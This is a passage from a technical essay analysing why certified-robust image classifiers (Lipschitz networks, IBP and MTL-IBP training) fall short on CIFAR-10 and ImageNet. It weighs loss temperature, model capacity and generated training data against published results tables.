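At low τ the loss is almost linear in the margin, so training maximizes the average margin and fails to fit the two middle points in exchange for larger margins on the outer four. At high τ the points with the smallest margins dominate the loss. In this example the minimizer fits every point once τ exceeds log 3, about 1.1. At the usual default of τ = 1, exactly minimizing the loss still doesn't fit every point, although a perfect fit exists.

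Béthune and colleagues partly attribute Lipschitz networks' reputation for low accuracy to this default. They measured the effect of τ with a convolutional network of 1.6 million weights on CIFAR-10, without data augmentation. The accuracies are for images outside the training set.

| τ | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40.6% | 37.0% | 33.5% | 29.7% |
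| 0.5 | 45.0% | 39.8% | 34.8% | 30.4% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 43.3% | 36.2% | 29.3% |
| 2 | 56.8% | 44.6% | 33.0% | 23.1% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 42.9% | 25.5% | 13.1% |
| 8 | 62.8% | 30.8% | 10.0% | 2.0% |

Clean accuracy rises by 22 points from the lowest temperature to the highest. Certified accuracy is highest at τ = 2 for a radius of 36/255 and at τ = 0.5 for 108/255. Raising τ also widens the gap between accuracy under PGD attack and certified accuracy. At a radius of 36/255, the two were 52.5% and 30.8% with τ = 8, and 39.5% and 37.0% with τ = 0.25.

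Tuning the temperature does not remove the tradeoff, though. No setting in the table certifies more than 45% of images at 36/255, so the rest of this small network's shortfall must have another cause.

### Training loss and test loss

Lipschitz networks have a generalization guarantee that ordinary networks lack. For inputs in a bounded region and a loss of limited slope, Béthune and colleagues prove that the lowest training loss among 1-Lipschitz functions converges to the lowest expected loss among them as the number of training images grows. A function of limited slope cannot memorize an image without also changing its output for nearby inputs, and with enough images these neighbourhoods cover the region.

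The theorem does not give a rate, and in 3,072 dimensions "enough" data can be an enormous amount. With 50,000 images, the run with random labels had a 91-point gap between certified training and test accuracy. Only experiments with true labels can therefore give practical reassurance.

Béthune and colleagues trained the same network on fractions of the CIFAR-10 training set. Going from 25,000 to 50,000 images changed certified accuracy at radius 36/255 by −0.2 to 1.3 points for temperatures (τ) up to 2, and raised it by 3.2 points at τ = 4 and 2.1 points at τ = 8. At low temperatures, they found a narrow gap between training and validation accuracy and a plateau that they describe as underfitting. Closing the gap took more images at higher temperatures.

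Of two networks trained on FashionMNIST with a final τ of 2, one had 78.4% clean accuracy on training images and 77.5% on validation images, and the other had 77.9% and 77.2%. Nearly all of their error was therefore already present on the training images. The two networks started from different weights and temperatures but gave the same answer on 93.5% of validation images, so the final loss seems to have determined what they learned much more than the optimization path did.

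### The argument for a capacity limit

Other researchers treat limited capacity as a real obstacle. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) notes that Lipschitz certification imposes strict regularization and cites earlier evidence that robust learning needs extra capacity. Its LiResNet architecture makes the Lipschitz constant of a deep network easier to bound. An ordinary residual block adds a non-linear branch g(x) to its input x, and the simplest bound on the block's Lipschitz constant is 1 plus the constant of g. LiResNet uses a linear branch Wx, so the block is a single matrix, I + W. If W is −0.5 times the identity, the simple bound gives 1.5, but the true constant is 0.5. The paper also introduces a loss, EMMA, which adjusts the logits of the wrong classes before computing cross-entropy. LiResNet and EMMA together brought deterministic certificates to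 ImageNet for the first time.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, offer a theoretical argument. They show that, with high probability,

training margin loss ≥ test error − 2 · complexity − a small term,

where the margin loss falls from 1 to 0 as the gap grows from zero to a chosen size m. Complexity here means Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the available functions can fit random labels. For a network with Lipschitz constant L, they bound it by L/m times the average length of an image. They infer that a small L keeps the training loss high.

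This inference is weak. The inequality is a bound on the generalization gap with its terms rearranged, so it allows a low training loss whenever test error is low. A CIFAR-10 image with pixel values between 0 and 1 typically has a length above 10, so even for m = 2 the complexity bound exceeds 5 and the right-hand side is negative, which gives the inference no support. The small network of Béthune and colleagues did fit random labels, with certificates for most of them.

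Lai and colleagues also plot the gaps on training images and find none above 2.0, even when the loss rewards large gaps more strongly. This is evidence that the gaps have some ceiling, but 2.0 is ten times the gap that a certificate at 36/255 requires.

Their remedy, the logit annealing loss, is useful whether or not the theory is right. It equals

−T · (1 − p)^β · log p,

where p is the probability of the correct class after subtracting an offset ξ from its logit and dividing all logits by T. They use T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5. With only two classes, an image with a gap of 0.2 would have p = 0.08, and the factor (1 − p)^5 would keep 65% of its loss. At a gap of 2, p would be 0.5 and the factor would keep 3%. Training therefore stops spending effort on images that already have a wide gap.

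In a ten-layer network on CIFAR-10, replacing cross-entropy with this loss raised certified accuracy from 62.1% to 63.4% at 36/255 and from 29.2% to 32.6% at 108/255, but lowered clean accuracy from 77.5% to 76.9%. The annealing may matter less than the offset and temperature. On CIFAR-100, certified accuracy at 36/255 stayed between 35.5% and 35.7% for every β tested from 1 to 7, though the comparison did not include β = 0, which would turn annealing off.

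### Certified accuracy by model size

The other half of the remedy is cheaper orthogonal layers, which allow larger networks. The block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layer of Lai and colleagues computes its weight matrix from an unconstrained matrix V as

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

This W reverses every direction spanned by the columns of V and leaves perpendicular directions unchanged, so it is exactly orthogonal. Earlier methods approximated orthogonality in repeated steps, which took more memory or time and sometimes exceeded the Lipschitz limit.

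Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, instead update orthogonal matrices directly. Each step keeps the matrices orthogonal except for small errors, which the method corrects once per epoch. They also drop convolutions. They prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around at the edges preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign, so LipNeXt shifts some channels by one pixel and uses orthogonal matrices for the mixing.

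The table shows CIFAR-10 test results for networks trained without generated images. CPL and AOL are earlier designs from 2022, and the BRONet models in the table were trained with the logit annealing loss.

| Network | Weights | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | 236M | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
| AOL | 136M | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| LiResNet | 83M | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
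| BRONet, medium | 37M | 81.2% | 69.7% | 55.6% | 40.7% |
| BRONet, large | 68M | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64M | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256M | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

Size is a poor predictor of certified accuracy across different network designs. The medium BRONet has less than a sixth of CPL's weights, yet its certified accuracy at 36/255 is 5 points higher. AOL has the lowest clean accuracy and the highest certified accuracy at 108/255, much like a network trained at low temperature.

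Quadrupling the number of weights in LipNeXt raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues report that certified accuracy fell as they scaled up further. They call this robust overfitting and attribute it to the small dataset. They compared networks of different sizes, whereas Rice and colleagues found a decline during a single run. The drop in certified accuracy has another possible explanation, because raising the temperature also increases clean accuracy and leaves fewer certificates at large radii. On CIFAR-100, which has just as many training images, the larger LipNeXt did better at every radius. Hu and colleagues do not report certified accuracy on the training images, which would help to separate the explanations. They also give no training figure for their statement that earlier Lipschitz networks often underfit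 even CIFAR-100.

Increasing network size also helps on larger datasets. Hu and colleagues trained 32-layer networks of increasing width on 400 ImageNet classes and certified them at a radius of 1, about seven times 36/255.

| Width | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 1,456 | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 2,048 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% |

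Each step roughly doubled the number of weights, up to a billion, and added almost 2 points of certified accuracy. Depth helped less, as going from 32 to 128 layers at width 2,048 added 0.6 points. On all 1,000 classes at 36/255, LipNeXt certified 40.3% of images with one billion weights and 41.2% with two billion, compared with 37.6% for a BRONet with 86 million.

### Loss, layers and size

Some missing certificates do not indicate a poor fit. Lai and colleagues' AutoAttack results on a medium BRONet make it possible to sort the uncertified CIFAR-10 test images by cause.

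| Test images | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified without perturbation | 18.9% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| Correct, but AutoAttack succeeds | 5.0% | 11.4% | 18.5% |
| AutoAttack fails, but no proof | 6.2% | 14.4% | 22.2% |
| Proved robust | 69.9% | 55.3% | 40.4% |

At 108/255, more than a fifth of the images withstand the attack but have no certificate. The certificate assumes that the network is as steep in the worst direction as its global limit allows, but the network may be less steep near a given image. A tighter certificate could therefore help at this radius, unlike in IBP training at 8/255, where a perfect verifier would add less than 3 points.

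An ImageNet experiment by Lai and colleagues separates the effects of the loss and the layers on the remaining errors. Replacing LiResNet's loss with a new one raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%. Replacing a learned layer with a fixed pooling step then raised it to 37.1%, and BRO layers raised it to 37.6%. At 108/255, the loss contributed 1.8 of the 2.7 points gained. The loss mattered more than either change to the layers. It had far less effect than in the small networks of Béthune and colleagues, probably because LiResNet's original loss already suited a Lipschitz network.

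A badly chosen loss can therefore account for most of the apparent underfitting in a small Lipschitz network, so it is the first thing to rule out. With a reasonable loss, better layers raise accuracy on ImageNet by about a point, and larger networks raise it by several. Clean and certified accuracy on ImageNet both keep rising as networks grow to billions of weights, which suggests that the smaller networks were underfitting, although only their certified training accuracy could confirm this. On CIFAR-10, the same growth stops helping at the larger radii, so too little capacity is a much less convincing explanation there.

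## Extra training data as a test of the diagnosis

Too few training images might explain the missing certificates on CIFAR-10 if too little capacity does not. Adding images also tests whether a network underfits. A larger training set is harder to memorize, and a test image is more likely to resemble something in it, so the generalization gap usually narrows. But the added images do not make the training set easier to fit, and as long as training error doesn't fall, test error can improve by at most the size of the old gap.

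If extra data improves performance, there was a generalization gap to close. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may underfit, the new images may be of poor quality, or training may have been too short to use them.

### Generated images in adversarial training

Most of these experiments use artificial images. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, obtained the first large gains as follows:

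1. Train an image generator and an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.
2. Draw a million or more images from the generator and label them with the classifier.
3. Run adversarial training on batches that mix original and generated images.

The best generator tested was a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps. Compared with training on the original images alone, training with 100 million generated images raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 50.6% to 58.5% for a ResNet-18 and from 57.1% to 66.1% for the largest Wide ResNet tested.

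The generator learned from the same 50,000 images, so the gains also mean that adversarial training on the originals fails to use some of the useful information in them. Mixup, which blends training images, recovers little of it. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues looked up the nearest neighbour of each new image among training images, test images and other new images. The neighbour was a training image for 90% of the mixup images and a test image for 4%, while both shares were 29% for the diffusion model's images. Even blurry images drawn from a normal distribution fitted to each class raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points.

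Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used a newer diffusion model and varied the number of generated images. Every epoch still contained 50,000 images, 30% of them original, so the generated images replaced repeats of the original ones and added no training computation. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for a Wide ResNet trained for 400 epochs at 8/255.

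| Generated images | Best epoch | Accuracy at best epoch | Accuracy at last epoch | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% | −9.08 |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% | −6.86 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% | −5.43 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% | −0.80 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% | +0.01 |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% | +0.15 |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.53% | 64.51% | −0.02 |

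Without generated images, the gap between training and test accuracy under attack was nearly 60 points at the last epoch. As Wang and colleagues added images, training accuracy fell and test accuracy rose, as expected of a network with a wide gap. With 500,000 images, test accuracy no longer declined late in training, and it was 8 points higher at the best epoch, a gain that early stopping cannot provide.

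After that, using a hundred times as many images added less than 2 points. Wang and colleagues attribute this plateau to the network's limited capacity. With 20 million generated images, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised final accuracy from 63.8% to 67.3%. But without generated images, doubling the epochs to 800 left it at about 45%. A larger network with 50 million images reached 70.7%. Once there are enough images, adversarial training is also limited by how well the network fits them, and the remedies are a larger network and more epochs.

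Later work suggests that scaling up current methods will not be enough. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, cite a scaling study by Bartoldson and colleagues, who concluded that matching human performance on CIFAR-10 this way would take far more computation than training recent large language models. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) therefore uses the diffusion model's images and also trains the classifier to align its internal representations with the diffusion model's. It reports consistent improvements across datasets.

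### How many images robustness requires

Theory gives reasons to expect a shortage of data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes of random points with d coordinates. The average point is θ in one class and −θ in the other. The entries of θ typically have size 1, while the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ of order d^(1/4). A single coordinate gives little information about the class, but all of them together determine it almost perfectly.

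One labelled example is enough for ordinary classification. Multiplying the example by its label, +1 or −1, gives the weights w of a linear classifier. These weights are θ plus noise. On a new point from the positive class, the signal contributes about d to the score, and the noise contributes less if the constant in σ is small.

An attacker who can move every coordinate by ε lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is mostly noise, so the reduction is about ε·d·σ, which exceeds the signal once ε is larger than 1/σ. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in the weights by a factor of √n, and the reduction becomes ε·d·σ/√n. The signal wins again when

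n > ε²σ², which is of order ε²√d.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, robust error is close to the 50% expected from random guessing. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 values, so √d is about 55, but this number is only a rough guide because the theorem's constants are unknown.

How many more examples robustness requires depends on the data. In a second model, where every coordinate is +1 or −1, a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of the two values needs no more examples for robustness than for ordinary accuracy. MNIST images are nearly black and white, which may explain why adversarially trained networks show only a small gap between training and test accuracy under attack on that dataset. On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues found that a network that correctly classified almost all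 its training images under attack did so for only 47% of test images.

The additional examples need not have labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part. The stability part measures whether predictions change under perturbation, which requires no labels to check. Consistent with this, a Wide ResNet trained with the generated images reached 58.2% robust accuracy, almost 4 points more than without them, even when Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues labelled the images with a classifier that was only 74% accurate.

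More data is not guaranteed to help, though. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that a larger training set can increase the difference in generalization between robust and ordinary models.

Prach and Lampert construct a more extreme example, in which the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the dimension. For 50,000 training points, their construction has 23 coordinates. The first 22 are each +1 or −1 at random, and a fixed but arbitrary rule assigns a class to each of the 2²² combinations. The last coordinate is a tiny number whose sign gives the class. An ordinary classifier can use that sign alone, but a small perturbation can erase it, so a robust classifier has to use the rule. A classifier that applied the rule to every combination would be perfectly robust. However, the training points cover at most 1.2% of the combinations, and any algorithm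 can only guess the classes of the rest, so its average robust accuracy is below 51%.

CIFAR-10 partly resembles this example. Prach and Lampert split its images into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. The components after the first 512 account for about 2% of the variance. An ordinary network given only those components still classified 85% of test images correctly, but a Lipschitz network could certify only 9% of its training images. The first 16 components account for 72% of the variance. A Lipschitz network trained on them alone, without augmentation, certified 97% of its training images, but even an ordinary network classified only 43% of test images correctly. Ordinary training can thus rely on faint patterns that generalize well, while robust training has to use stronger ones that need more examples to generalize.

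### Lipschitz networks that fit CIFAR-10

Prach and Lampert report certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 on both unmodified training images and test images, a comparison that few papers publish. After 3,000 epochs, a convolutional Lipschitz network reached 93% certified accuracy on the training images and 62% on the test images. The network did not underfit, since its certified error on the training images was only 7%, and the gap between training and test accuracy accounted for the other 31 points of its 38% test error.

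A fully connected Lipschitz network trained without augmentation, and with a loss that required larger margins, certified almost every training image even at a radius of 1. Prach and Lampert call this robust overfitting, but they use the term for a wide gap between training and test results in the finished network. Their plots do not show test accuracy falling during training.

They then trained on fractions of CIFAR-10 and increased the number of epochs to keep total computation constant. Each doubling of the training set raised certified test accuracy by about 5 points. More computation on a fixed set helped much less, and its benefit levelled off. They conclude that the amount of data is the main factor in robust performance.

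The evidence for that conclusion is strong for Lipschitz networks at this small radius, but it does not cover IBP training at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, where networks misclassify about half of the unperturbed test images. Prach and Lampert also acknowledge that a network large enough for 50,000 images may be too small for many more. When they added up to a million generated images without enlarging their Lipschitz networks, the gains eventually shrank.

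### Generated images in certified training

*On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) tested four Lipschitz designs with up to 10 million images generated by Wang and colleagues. ℓ∞-dist Net and SortNet limit sensitivity to ℓ∞ perturbations, while LOT and GloroNet do so for ℓ2. As in the adversarial experiments, 70% of the images in each epoch were generated and the epoch stayed the same size. The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, for the longest CIFAR-10 runs and the largest versions of LOT and GloroNet.

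| Network | Radius | Original images only | Best with generated images | Certified gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-dist Net | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 57.19% / 34.00% | 62.02% / 37.53% | 3.53 |
| SortNet, with dropout | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 53.36% / 39.05% | 52.41% / 40.70% | 1.65 |
| SortNet, no dropout | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 54.81% / 36.50% | 54.75% / 41.78% | 5.28 |
| LOT | ℓ2, 36/255 | 76.62% / 64.39% | 81.42% / 69.05% | 4.66 |
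| GloroNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 79.33% / 65.21% | 80.28% / 68.12% | 2.91 |

Every design improved with the extra data, so each had a generalization gap that lowered its certified accuracy. The largest gain overstates the benefit because it is measured from 36.50%, while the best SortNet without generated images certified 39.72%. The improvement over that result is about 2 points. On CIFAR-100, SortNet without dropout rose from 9.20% to 17.28%. Altstidl and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and they estimate that a different random seed or a small change of settings can shift certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point.

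Longer training helped only in combination with the generated images. Extending LOT's training from 200 to 600 epochs raised certified accuracy from 67.58% to 69.05% with them, but left it at about 64.5% without them.

Certified accuracy at the last epoch was always within 0.5 points of its value at the best epoch, with or without generated images. Adversarial training on the original images lost 9 points between its best and last epochs. These four designs therefore show no meaningful robust overfitting, even though more data helps them.

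Going from 1 million to 10 million generated images changed certified accuracy by at most 0.1 points for SortNet without dropout, LOT and GloroNet, and lowered it by 0.5 points for ℓ∞-dist Net. Altstidl and colleagues contrast this plateau with adversarial training, where going from 1 million to 100 million images added about 2.5 points. This comparison overstates the difference, because in those adversarial runs Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues also trained five times as long on the larger set. When Wang and colleagues kept the network and the number of epochs fixed, going from 1 million to 50 million images added only about 1 point.

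The gains are also much smaller than real images might have brought. Adding 1 million images to 50,000 is 4.4 doublings. At 5 points per doubling, certified accuracy would rise by 22 points, but LOT and GloroNet gained only 3 to 5. That rate may not hold so far beyond the original dataset, and generated images may help less than real ones. Underfitting could also explain the small gains, because a network that has closed its generalization gap can improve further only by fitting better, which limited capacity or training time could prevent.

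### SortNet with and without dropout

SortNet is the clearest example of how a generalization gap can lower certified accuracy even when that accuracy does not decline during training. It was originally trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training to discourage memorization. In runs of 3,000 epochs on the original images, removing dropout widened the gap from 4.16 to 12.89 points and cut certified accuracy from 39.72% to 37.44%. With 5 million generated images, the network without dropout reached 41.71%, slightly above the best run with dropout, which reached 41.32%.

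Dropout was therefore useful while data was scarce. With enough images, there was little overfitting left for it to prevent, and its restriction on the network may have become a small disadvantage. Early stopping would not have helped either version, because certified accuracy hardly fell during training.

However, Altstidl and colleagues measured the gap on clean accuracy and reported no certified accuracy for the training images. Clean and certified accuracy can move in opposite directions. Removing dropout raised clean test accuracy from 53.38% to 56.09% but lowered certified accuracy. Adding generated images then lowered clean accuracy to 54.36% but raised certified accuracy by more than 4 points. That gain came from wider margins on test images rather than more correct predictions. Across all four designs, larger reductions in the clean gap accompanied larger certified gains, so the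 clean gap is a useful proxy, but it doesn't show how large the certified gap is.

SortNet fits even its training data badly. Adding the clean gap to clean test accuracy gives a clean training accuracy of about 57.5% with dropout and 69% without, so even the less restricted network misclassified almost a third of its clean training images. Altstidl and colleagues report that enough generated images closed most of the gap in every design. SortNet's clean training accuracy must then have dropped to near its test accuracy of 54%, so almost all of its remaining clean error was underfitting.

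### The collapse of MTL-IBP

The only evidence for networks trained on interval bounds is one experiment in an appendix. Altstidl and colleagues added generated images to the training data for MTL-IBP, a method from De Palma and colleagues that mixes the loss under attack with the IBP loss in a proportion α. Certified accuracy at 8/255 fell to zero, and Altstidl and colleagues concluded that the method cannot benefit from generated data.

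The caption of their results table appears to swap its two labels, since the values labeled certified are higher than those labeled clean, which is impossible. With the labels switched, clean accuracy rises to about 95% while certified accuracy disappears, as happens in ordinary training without perturbations.

Doubling the number of epochs postponed the collapse, which suggests that the ramp-up of the perturbation radius caused it. If the program measures the ramp-up in passes over the whole training set, including the generated images, while each epoch still contains only 50,000 images, every added image lengthens the ramp-up. Training can then end before the radius reaches its target.

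The table sorts the runs at α = 0.5 by number of passes, which is images processed divided by images available. An asterisk marks accuracies from verification runs that stopped after 24 hours and cover only some of the test images.

| Generated images | Epochs | Passes | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 520 | 520 | 54.68% | 35.95% |
| None | 260 | 260 | 53.69% | 35.08% |
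| 50,000 | 520 | 260 | 55.64% | 34.74% |
| 100,000 | 520 | 173 | 55.88% | 34.57% |
| 50,000 | 260 | 130 | 55.46% | 34.14% |
| 200,000 | 520 | 104 | 57.34% | 33.05% |
| 100,000 | 260 | 87 | 57.70% | 32.04% |
| 200,000 | 260 | 52 | 66.04%* | 21.07%* |
| 500,000 | 520 | 47 | 68.63%* | 17.57%* |
| 1 million | 520 | 25 | 79.10%* | 0.54%* |
| 500,000 | 260 | 24 | 79.31%* | 0.34%* |
| 5 million | 520 | 5 | 94.60%* | 0.00%* |

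Certified accuracy falls with each row of the table, except between two runs with the same number of passes, which differ by only 0.34 points. The run with 1 million images and 520 epochs almost matches the run with half as many of each. The number of images alone predicts the outcome much less well, since 200,000 generated images gave 33% or 21% depending on the length of training.

The sharp drop lies between 87 and 52 passes, as expected if the ramp-up takes, say, 80 passes. With 200,000 generated images, the training set is five times its original size, so the ramp-up would need 400 epochs. If the radius rises linearly, a 260-epoch run would end at 65% of the target radius, or 5.2/255. With 5 million images, a 520-epoch run would reach about 6% of the target, or 0.5/255.

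This explanation is inferred from the published accuracies, and nobody has confirmed it in the program's code. Another feature of the collapsed networks supports it. Altstidl and colleagues note that verification of the networks with zero certified accuracy often finished quickly because a PGD attack had already succeeded. If only the bound had failed, the attack half of the loss should still have left some robustness, as it does in adversarial training. The networks had none, so the attacks used in training were probably also very weak. Catastrophic overfitting could produce the same vulnerability if those attacks took a single step, but it would not explain why the results correlate with the number of passes.

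Schedules need adjusting when the size of the dataset changes. *Reproducing Our NeurIPS 2020 Paper*, auto_LiRPA's instructions for a related certified training method, includes a recipe for a tenth of MNIST with a ramp-up of 3,200 epochs and learning rate cuts at epochs 3,700 and 4,000. Another recipe on the same page cuts the learning rate at epochs 120 and 140.

Only the runs near the top of the table bear on underfitting, because their ramp-up would have finished well before training ended. In those runs, adding 50,000 generated images lowered certified accuracy by about 1 point at both training lengths. In adversarial training, adding the same number raised accuracy by 1.3 points at the best epoch and 3.6 points at the last. We would expect no gain in certified accuracy if the network underfits, but these are single runs with few added images. A proper test would set the ramp-up to a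 fixed number of weight updates, train on a million generated images for long enough to use them, and also report certified accuracy on the training images.
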